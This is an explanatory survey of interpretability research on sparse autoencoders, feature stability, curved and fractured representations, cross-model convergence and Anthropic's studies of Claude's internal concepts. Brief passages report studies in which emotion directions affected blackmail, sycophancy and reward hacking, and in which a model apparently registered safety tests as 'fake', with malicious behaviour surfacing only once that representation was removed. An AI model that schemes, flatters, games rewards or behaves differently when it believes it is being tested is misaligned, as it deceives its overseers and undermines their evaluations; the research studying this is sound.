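Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so an SAE can't be checked against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed an average of 20 of them, each at a random strength, to make each activation vector.

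They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, giving each one the correct number of features and the expected number active at a time. The types differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. TopK allows a fixed number of active features on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka learns nested sets of features of increasing size.

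When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four types now explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of feature activity, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nine features in ten. A feature as rare as Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of tokens in Bricken and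 colleagues' training text, would not be in that 9%.

The artificial activations were constructed as sums of directions, so the failure is evidence against using SAEs to find directions. It leaves open whether networks represent concepts as directions.

### Baselines with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that they had partly prevented from learning. They built three baselines by restricting either the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or the decoder, which holds the directions:

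- Frozen Decoder: the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: each direction can move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting value (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder weights keep their random starting values, and the SAE learns only the directions and the threshold at which each feature becomes active.

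They trained all of these on 500 million tokens, using activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each SAE had 73,728 features. If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had found the model's own features, the fully trained SAEs should have scored much higher than the others.

The interpretability score, which resembles the one Bills and colleagues used for neurons, measures how well a language model can use an automatic description of a feature to identify which of 100 passages activate it. Probing takes the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Causal editing replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages the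 edit's success at changing the country and at preserving the other facts.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK with about 160 features active per token.

| SAE | Variation explained | Probing (guessing: 0.50) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

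The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. Features in the Soft-Frozen Decoder responded to expressions about future events and deadlines, among other things. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot use the standard scores to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They said they were criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves.

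The headline figures make the baselines look slightly better than they were, because they use the best baseline for each score. No single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on every score. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. In two of those layers, every SAE scored close to 0.5 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would preserve every fact that should be preserved, so the test could barely distinguish good SAEs from bad ones in those layers.

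The baselines were also only partly random. In the two decoder baselines, the encoder could still learn when each feature should be active, and the interpretability score depends on that. In Freiesleben's terms, training could produce coactivation. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

Even so, the editing result casts doubt on the idea that a successful edit proves an SAE has found the model's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the Soft-Frozen Decoder had a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of being able to reach any given direction, yet it edited facts as well as the trained SAE did. Presumably it combined several nearly random directions to get the same effect. The probing result has a simpler explanation, which is that some of the tens of thousands of features will track sentiment by chance. Szegedy and colleagues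 had similarly found random directions that picked out images with a common theme, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had with sentences.

Another test randomises the network instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs produce features even from untrained transformers with random weights. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled their model's weights, although the features they could still interpret were mostly for single tokens. A feature for a single token is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is stronger evidence, because an untrained network would not be expected to respond alike to a Russian description of the bridge and a photograph of it.

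### Different runs, different features

If features belong to the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs differing only in their random starting weights learned substantially different features. In the same year, Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a single correct set of features for describing a network.

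Two later results make this instability look less serious. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) summarise both in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Lan and colleagues found that the features span similar spaces even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and lie in small subspaces that do recur from run to run.

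The face example from Locatello and colleagues' proof shows how this can happen. One run might return a direction for lighting and one for head angle, and another run might return their sum and difference. The two pairs look unrelated, but they span the same plane and contain the same information. The plane is then a property of the network, but the choice of axes within it comes from the tool.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether features become more reproducible with more data. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B activations for 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They matched every feature to one in the larger-data SAE twice, once by encoder weights and once by direction, and counted it as shared only if both matches gave the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

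| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction was almost as good with far less data as it was for the 500-million-token SAE, and interpretability scores sometimes fell as the data increased. An SAE can therefore score as well as another without having the same features. Having the same partner does not by itself show that paired features respond to the same things. In one pair of moderate similarity, a feature for words about cancer and other medical topics had a partner for mathematical expressions and code. In a very similar pair, both features responded to comparatives such as those followed by "than".

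Even the agreement in the table may be somewhat inflated, because the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, which is unlikely to be a coincidence with thousands of features. Korznikov and colleagues found that early in training, when most of the improvement in reconstruction has already happened, an SAE's directions are still close to their starting values.

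Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, two SAEs will converge on the same features if there is a single best set and training finds it. In that case, the share of matches should rise with more data, as it did. But the comparison stops at a tenth of the full data, so it does not show whether the share would approach 100%.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a network could have a definite set of features even though different SAEs extract different ones. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and assume that every vector a model produces combines a few directions, called atoms, from one large, fixed set. They prove that if texts combine the atoms in enough different ways, no other equally economical set describes the vectors exactly. With a smaller set, some texts would require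 at least twice as many features.

They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person needs to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better.

A second proof concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. Under certain conditions, such an SAE should still recover the most common atoms, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) from two large models:

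- About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every one of five larger SAEs.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, shared at most 15%, and typically about 1%.
- Both broad features and the narrower ones within them were, on average, easiest to find in the two largest SAEs.

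Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the size of one model's embeddings, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so matches of 0.7 are not due to chance. Frozen random directions did well on some of the usual metrics, but independent sets of them would not match this closely.

The theory also offers a possible explanation for why features split as SAEs grow. This splitting had suggested that there was no right level of detail. In the smallest SAE, one feature responded to nearly all the tested texts starting with "a". With 2,048 features, the closest equivalent responded to only 24% of the texts starting with "ab", which now had their own feature. With 131,072 features, the SAE still had an "ab" feature, but it also had a general "a" feature that responded to 95% of the "ab" texts. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, the general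 feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. Some splitting may therefore come from limiting the number of active features too strictly.

These results are good evidence that SAEs can find a stable core of features, but weaker evidence that atoms exist, because the theory assumes that representations are sums of directions and stable features could arise in other ways. Peng and colleagues tested only embeddings, not the residual streams that most SAE research examines. The SAE whose features persisted had at most about a third more features than the space had dimensions, while Korznikov and colleagues' experiments used 32 times as many features as dimensions.

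The largest SAEs for the two models had about 11,000 features with closely matching activations. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models, and perhaps people, are pushed to use the same concepts because these describe the world efficiently. That would support the concept claim. But features that recur in two models might also reflect the common structure of the texts, so agreement between the models does not show how either model uses the features.

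### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts may not fit along a single direction. Goodfire, a company that studies network internals, collects examples of curved representations in its overview *The World Inside Neural Networks*. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in loops, and years in history along a smooth curve.

A simplified case shows what an SAE would make of this. Suppose the twelve months lie evenly around a circle, with January at 0 degrees and each later month 30 degrees further round:

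position of month m = (cos 30m°, sin 30m°), with m = 0 for January

January scores 1 along the direction that points to it, December and February score 0.87, November and March score 0.5, and the rest score zero or less. A feature with that direction and a threshold just above 0.87 responds only to January. Twelve such features identify every month, so the direction claim holds for each month separately. But "time of year" is a position on the circle, and no single direction represents it. A list of the twelve features also would not show that December is next to January.

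Goodfire calls this "shattering" a curve. In its example from a real model, words that rhyme or nearly rhyme with "-ore" lie along a curve. The SAE features that reconstruct the curve have automatic labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", and geometry descriptions involving triangles, none of which are about rhyme. Inaccurate labels may be part of the problem, as they may have been in Huang and colleagues' tests of neurons, but even a correct label for each feature would not describe the whole curve.

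The shape also matters for steering. The midpoint of a straight line from January to July is the centre of the circle, which is not the position of any month. Goodfire demonstrated the problem in a small model trained to predict the next image of a car in a valley. The model's representations of the car's position formed a curve. When the researchers moved the representation along this curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hills, but when they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the images became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

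The experiment is good evidence that this model uses position along the curve, but the model was very simple and had only one object to track. For language models, Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. Correlations in when features are active can produce a curve even if the features' directions are unrelated, and Peng and colleagues could reconstruct the curves for dates and colours from small sets of SAE features. Both descriptions can fit the same points, so researchers need to know what the later layers compute from those points to choose between them.

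Curved representations support the claim that networks learn human concepts. The cycle of months is one such concept, and a network that arranges its representations of the months in that order has learned how the months relate to each other as well as the twelve individual words.

### Features compared with human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used concepts that people had already marked in photographs, such as the colours and patterns of birds, instead of automatic descriptions. They trained SAEs on embeddings from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and looked for the features that best matched each concept.

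They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of a feature's firings that are correct (P) with the share of the concept's instances that it catches (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The whisker neuron would score 0.77, since two thirds of its firings are correct and it fires on 90% of whisker images. Because an SAE may split a concept across several features, Klotz and colleagues also let up to three features together represent one concept.

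A match might depend on something that merely accompanies the concept, so they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in only one respect. In one pair, a bird's plain breast became spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stayed the same. Features matched to "spotted" should then switch on, and features matched to "plain" should switch off. The score is

average change for the added concept − average change for the removed concept

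If the "spotted" features switched on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" features switched off in 50%, the score would be 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

Trained SAEs did clearly better on this score than untrained SAEs and random activations, which both scored close to zero. Three established measures were less reliable. One hardly distinguished trained SAEs from random activations, another didn't distinguish them on the bird photographs, and the third gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. The results on the first score are some of the best evidence that training an SAE finds features that correspond to human concepts. But Klotz and colleagues compared the trained SAEs only with completely untrained ones, which are easier to beat than baselines that can learn half of their weights.

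Simple classifiers trained on the labels matched the concepts much better than any SAE did, so the embeddings contained information about these concepts that the SAEs had not isolated in a few features. An SAE's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

On the bird photographs, TopK SAEs with more features matched the labels better, but their features responded less reliably when the picture changed. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size, whereas Peng and colleagues expect larger ones to recover more atoms. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the SAEs that Klotz and colleagues tested had at most 4,096 features and in most cases used a fixed limit on active features.

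### What changes when a feature is removed

A feature can match a concept and still have an unpredictable effect on what the model does. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single features from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many different contexts. Each time, they recorded how the scores for all possible next words changed:

Δ = scores with the feature removed − scores with the feature kept

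If a feature for France always made "France" more likely and the alternatives less likely, these changes would point in nearly the same direction every time.

The researchers first examined features that had helped change which country a model names for a city, as in the Paris and Tokyo example. The table includes only features with at least eight usable contexts.

| SAE type | Features tested | One consistent direction | A looser low-dimensional pattern |
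|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |

Most of the others had effects that were too scattered to summarise or fitted none of the patterns Hoang and colleagues defined. The number with a consistent effect therefore depends partly on their criteria, but it is so small that slightly looser criteria would probably not change the conclusion.

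They also studied features that were active whenever the model copied a word from the prompt or followed a rule stated there. Only 3 of 239 such cases had effects in one consistent direction. Yet in a task where the model had to find certain words in a prompt and give the label that went with them, removing nine TopK features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average.

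A feature can be meaningful even if its effects are inconsistent. A feature that helps the model copy words, for example, should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. In Freiesleben's terms, it has a functional role, but that role is an operation rather than a fixed piece of content. The model depends on this feature, but the feature is poorly suited to steering because turning it up will have different effects in different prompts.

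### Judging features by their use

The steering demonstrations with the Golden Gate Bridge feature had encouraged researchers to expect that SAEs would give them practical control over models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods and found that even simple baselines did better than SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the comparison had understated how well SAEs can perform. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, SAEs steered models nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. This suggests that some of the poor results came from choosing the wrong features or misnaming them, rather than from a lack of useful ones. But this approach requires labelled examples of the concept, and a researcher who has those can train a classifier and use its direction instead, as Kim and colleagues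 did for stripes.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that its tests of SAEs on downstream tasks, meaning tasks that matter apart from interpretability, had given negative results, and that it was therefore giving SAE research a lower priority. That December a group led by Neel Nanda, a member of the team, argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks had made too little progress. They proposed that researchers judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete problem.

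On this view, researchers can use SAEs, simple classifiers or anything else that works without first settling what a network's true features are. That is reasonable if they want to detect or change a behaviour, but a method's usefulness is an unreliable guide to what the network represents. Korznikov and colleagues' nearly random directions were useful for editing facts. The features that Hoang and colleagues linked to copying were essential to the model, but had no fixed effect that researchers could use.

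SAEs may be more useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. Peng, Kleinberg, Garg and two colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. A classifier needs labelled examples, which nobody can collect for a concept they have not thought of. An SAE can suggest a candidate concept without such examples, and researchers can then test it directly, whether or not it is one of the network's own units. The results on artificial data matter most for this use, because SAEs most often missed rare features, and a concept that nobody has thought of may well be rare.

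## Whether training yields orderly or fractured concepts (2024–2026)

A network may have learned a concept that no tool manages to isolate, so doubts about extracted features do not settle whether networks learn concepts. From 2024 onwards, researchers debated that question separately. Some expected more capable networks to converge on similar and increasingly accurate representations of the world. Others suspected that a network could give all the right answers using a patchwork of partial solutions, without a unified concept of symmetry or addition.

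### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges what it calls "representational optimism", the hope that good representations develop on their own as researchers add data and computing power. The paper compares two networks that produce the same picture but were developed in very different ways.

Each network computes one picture, pixel by pixel. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Because position determines the whole input, the researchers could plot any hidden neuron's activation at every position. This map records everything the neuron does, so nobody has to guess its meaning from a sample of strong activations.

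The first network, which generates a picture of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site displayed 15 pictures, each generated by a network, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced variations by altering the networks' weights and sometimes adding neurons. Visitors had no set target and could choose whatever interested them.

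Kumar and colleagues made the comparison in four steps:

1. They rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers, without changing what it computes.
2. They gave a network with the same layers random weights and trained it to match the skull's colour at every pixel. They used stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure.
3. They mapped the neurons in both networks.
4. They varied one weight at a time in each network and redrew the picture.

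The two skulls look identical, but the neuron maps are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the researchers saw no symmetry in any of the 12 layers before the output. Many of its maps contain fine patterns that don't resemble any part of a skull.

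Changing one weight at a time showed a similar contrast. One weight in the evolved network controls the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. The researchers chose which examples to print, but they also published the results for all the weights.

### Fracture and entanglement

Based on these results, the researchers proposed the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to leave its concepts disordered. A representation is fractured if disconnected parts of the network handle the same concept in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, for example when the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the background foliage. The ideal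 is a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent things separate.

Symmetry makes the difference easy to see. A unified network could first compute a pixel's distance from the vertical midline, |x|, and draw both halves of the face from it:

colour = F(|x|, y)

A fractured network could learn the halves separately:

colour = L(x, y) on the left
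colour = R(x, y) on the right

If L and R mirror each other exactly, the pictures are the same. But changing a weight inside F might enlarge both eyes, while changing one inside L can enlarge only the left eye. A fractured concept would also only partly meet Freiesleben's two conditions, because each piece would be active for only some instances, and removing it would spoil the network's answers only for those.

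Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the disorder came from examining neurons instead of directions. They mapped the directions of greatest variation and shifted the weights in random combinations instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways. For this one trained network, the results count against the claim about directions as well as the one about neurons, although another choice of directions might have looked more orderly.

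### From a skull to a language model

The network was trained on only one picture and never had to draw a new one. Its loss depended only on getting each pixel right, so nothing in it favoured computing the two halves together. A language model, by contrast, is trained on addition in many settings, and a shared procedure would help it solve new sums. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough examples might unify a fractured concept. They suggest training on two skulls, then four, then eight, but leave that experiment to others.

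They also concede that the domain is a toy one, that they propose no remedy, and that the architecture of large models may already reduce the problem. They do not blame gradient descent alone. In a 2011 experiment, NEAT networks that evolved towards a fixed Picbreeder image, without people guiding the search, ended up with more neurons and connections than the original networks. The fixed target may therefore matter more than the algorithm.

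The evolved network is also an unusual standard of comparison. Symmetry arose early in the skull's ancestry, and later generations inherited it. People chose those ancestors by eye, and people like symmetrical pictures, so human taste may have helped produce neurons that match human concepts. The skull proves that an orderly network can exist, but not that ordinary training on a rich task would fail to produce one.

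For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent answers as evidence. OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three attempts, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, its successor GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but not the words at given positions in a sentence. It could also draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

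These examples are only hints, because each involves very few attempts and behaviour alone can't show whether a model's concepts are unified or fractured. A model may be able to add a thumb but have been trained on too few ape hands to draw one well. GPT-4's success doesn't show that its arithmetic is unified either, since the trained skull network was fractured and made no visible errors.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

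*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which Kumar and colleagues cite as an expression of optimism, proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same structure.

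Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. Few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And training favours simple solutions, so large networks are less likely to find needlessly different ones.

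They measured agreement between a vision model and a language model with pairs of images and captions. For each pair i, they found the k images most similar to image i according to the vision model, and the k captions most similar to caption i according to the language model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that belong to the same pairs:

score = average over i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

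Suppose k is 10 and the pair shows a harbour. If two of the ten nearest images belong to the same pairs as two of the ten nearest captions, the harbour pair scores 0.2. With 1,024 pairs, as in the original test, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models. But the highest similarity score between vision and language models was only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remainder was noise or a real difference.

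They also had a mathematical argument, for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one description. Certain learners, trained to tell which observations occur close together, arrive at vectors f that satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Renaming the events doesn't change these probabilities, so a learner that sees only images and one that sees only descriptions end up with the same similarities. In one test, arranging colours by how often they occur together in images roughly matched both the layout that language models produce and the one that people perceive. The proof does not cover real captions, which omit most of what is in a picture, or ideas that pictures may be unable to convey. Huh and colleagues doubted, for example, that any picture could convey a belief in freedom of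 speech.

If the hypothesis is right, it supports the concept claim only indirectly, because two networks could share a concept that no person has. A vision model's similarity to a language model is better evidence than its similarity to another vision model, because people wrote the text the language model was trained on. The score does not show which neurons or directions represent a concept, and neither does the similarity between the word vectors for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday".

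### How much the models agree

Later studies questioned how similarity between models was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways large models can look alike by chance. Some similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions even when the vectors are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high match by chance is more likely.

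To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, repeated the whole analysis many times, and found the score τ that chance exceeded only about 5% of the time. They then rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

After this correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

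In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. When they increased the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million and kept k, the number of neighbours compared, at 10, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When k instead grew with the collection, staying at about 1% of the items, agreement remained stable.

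*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the fall at least partly to scale, because the boundary around each item tightens when the collection grows and k stays fixed. Koepke and colleagues had said much the same, but they regarded agreement within that tighter boundary as necessary for full convergence. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections, so the finer structure existed, but vision and language models seem to arrange it differently.

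The studies also disagree about newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer agreed more with vision models as they improved on reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, but 0.46 with short, noisy ones from Wikipedia. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length was not the main cause. Performance on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement.

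Better captions raised the scores above 0.3, but pairs of models of the same kind reached about 0.5. Some of the gap may reflect sensitivity to wording. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes the models' ranking.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, a philosophical objection that comparing two models can't determine whether a state in either one represents "face" or, in an example from neuroscience, "face or socket". Agreement on broad categories is still some evidence for the concept claim, but it does not rule out fracture, because the score compares activations and not the computations behind them. The two skull networks, for example, would agree almost perfectly at their outputs.

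### Shared steps in a language model

To find out whether a model reuses a concept, researchers have to change its internal state and see what changes as a result. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features like those sparse autoencoders produce, and traced how these features affected one another on a given prompt. They then tested the hypotheses this suggested by altering the corresponding activations in the original model.

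One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised the answer, Austin, or worked out "Texas" first. Other prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

| What the researchers changed | What the model then answered |
|---|---|
| Suppressed the features for Dallas | Other state capitals |
| Suppressed the features for naming a capital | Something other than a capital |
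| Replaced the features for Texas with those for California | Sacramento |
| Replaced "opposite" with "synonym", using features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Replaced "small" with "hot", using features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Replaced the features that track the language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

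The model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas, which is good evidence that "Texas" was a real intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut to the answer operating alongside this step. The language results suggest that the model has a language-independent concept of oppositeness, a kind of reuse that fracture would prevent.

The researchers drew these conclusions from examples chosen among their successes, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To produce the switch to synonyms, they had to set the features to six times their natural activation. Given the doubts about whether extracted features belong to the network, the experiments are better evidence that the intermediate step exists than that these particular features represent it.

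Features were also only partly shared between languages. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three. On a wider set of translated paragraphs, the overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues describe models that, given a question requiring several facts, answer it in English but fail it in another language, so a model can evidently have a fact without being able to use it in every language.

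Addition is harder to classify. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated that the sum was near 92 and separately worked out that the last digit was 5, since 6 + 9 ends in 5. It combined these results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one. Kumar and colleagues count the model's addition method as evidence of fracture because it combines rough rules instead of using a single procedure.

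But the two parts have different functions, and the model used at least one of them far outside ordinary sums. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in tables, astronomical measurements and academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. Although this is an unfamiliar way to add, the model reuses it across very different texts, which it could not do if its concept of addition were fractured.

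### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started from concepts that people already have and computed a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for each of 171 emotion words. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, averaged its activations over those stories, and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in neutral text, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion.

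These directions responded to situations, not just to emotional words. When the researchers varied only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller, the emotion activations changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, another study from 2026, controlled for wording differently, by using input texts that contained no emotion words.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They then added an emotion direction to the activations while the model read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had a 50% chance of choosing an activity, "blissful"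 would raise that chance to about 77% and "hostile" would lower it to about 15%.

Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's natural activation had predicted the model's preferences. The directions therefore do more than reflect the stories they came from. But the added vectors were half as long as a typical activation vector, so the directions' ordinary influence is less certain, as it was for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The researchers also report effects on blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

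A direction obtained from stories also influenced choices between activities, which is evidence that the concept is shared between contexts rather than fractured. But averaging over 1,200 stories always gives a single direction, even if the model has several representations of fear for different situations, so the method can't show that the concept is fully unified.

### Concepts a model can put into words

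A third Anthropic study looked for the concepts that a model is ready to express. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience, where one theory holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. They calculated how a small change in an activation vector h at one layer affects the final layer's vector at the same position and later ones:

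J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They averaged over a thousand prompts so that J reflects what an activation disposes the model to say in general rather than in one context. Multiplying an activation vector by J and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words gives a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the high-scoring words included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

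The method can only return vocabulary items, so readable results alone do not show that the model thinks in human concepts. The interventions are more informative. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and made simple inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests the readout included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could expose malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

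They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and ablating the ethical concepts that this training had introduced largely reversed the improvement. This is unusually direct evidence that representations a person can name also guide what a model does.

But most of the model's features lay outside the workspace, and readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly uninterpretable. The method also has difficulty with concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to express. Concepts that people can name may therefore be important for deliberate reasoning but account for only a small part of what the network computes. The workspace theory also concerns consciousness, a separate question that Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discussed in a commentary, *Does Claude possess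 a conscious global workspace?*

### Concepts that people lack

Language models unsurprisingly acquire human concepts, since they learn from human writing. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* describes a study that used simple classifiers to search the program's activations for concepts that players use, such as king safety and material advantage. The study found parallels with human chess, including that AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces early. A network can therefore learn some human concepts without human examples, because they help it win.

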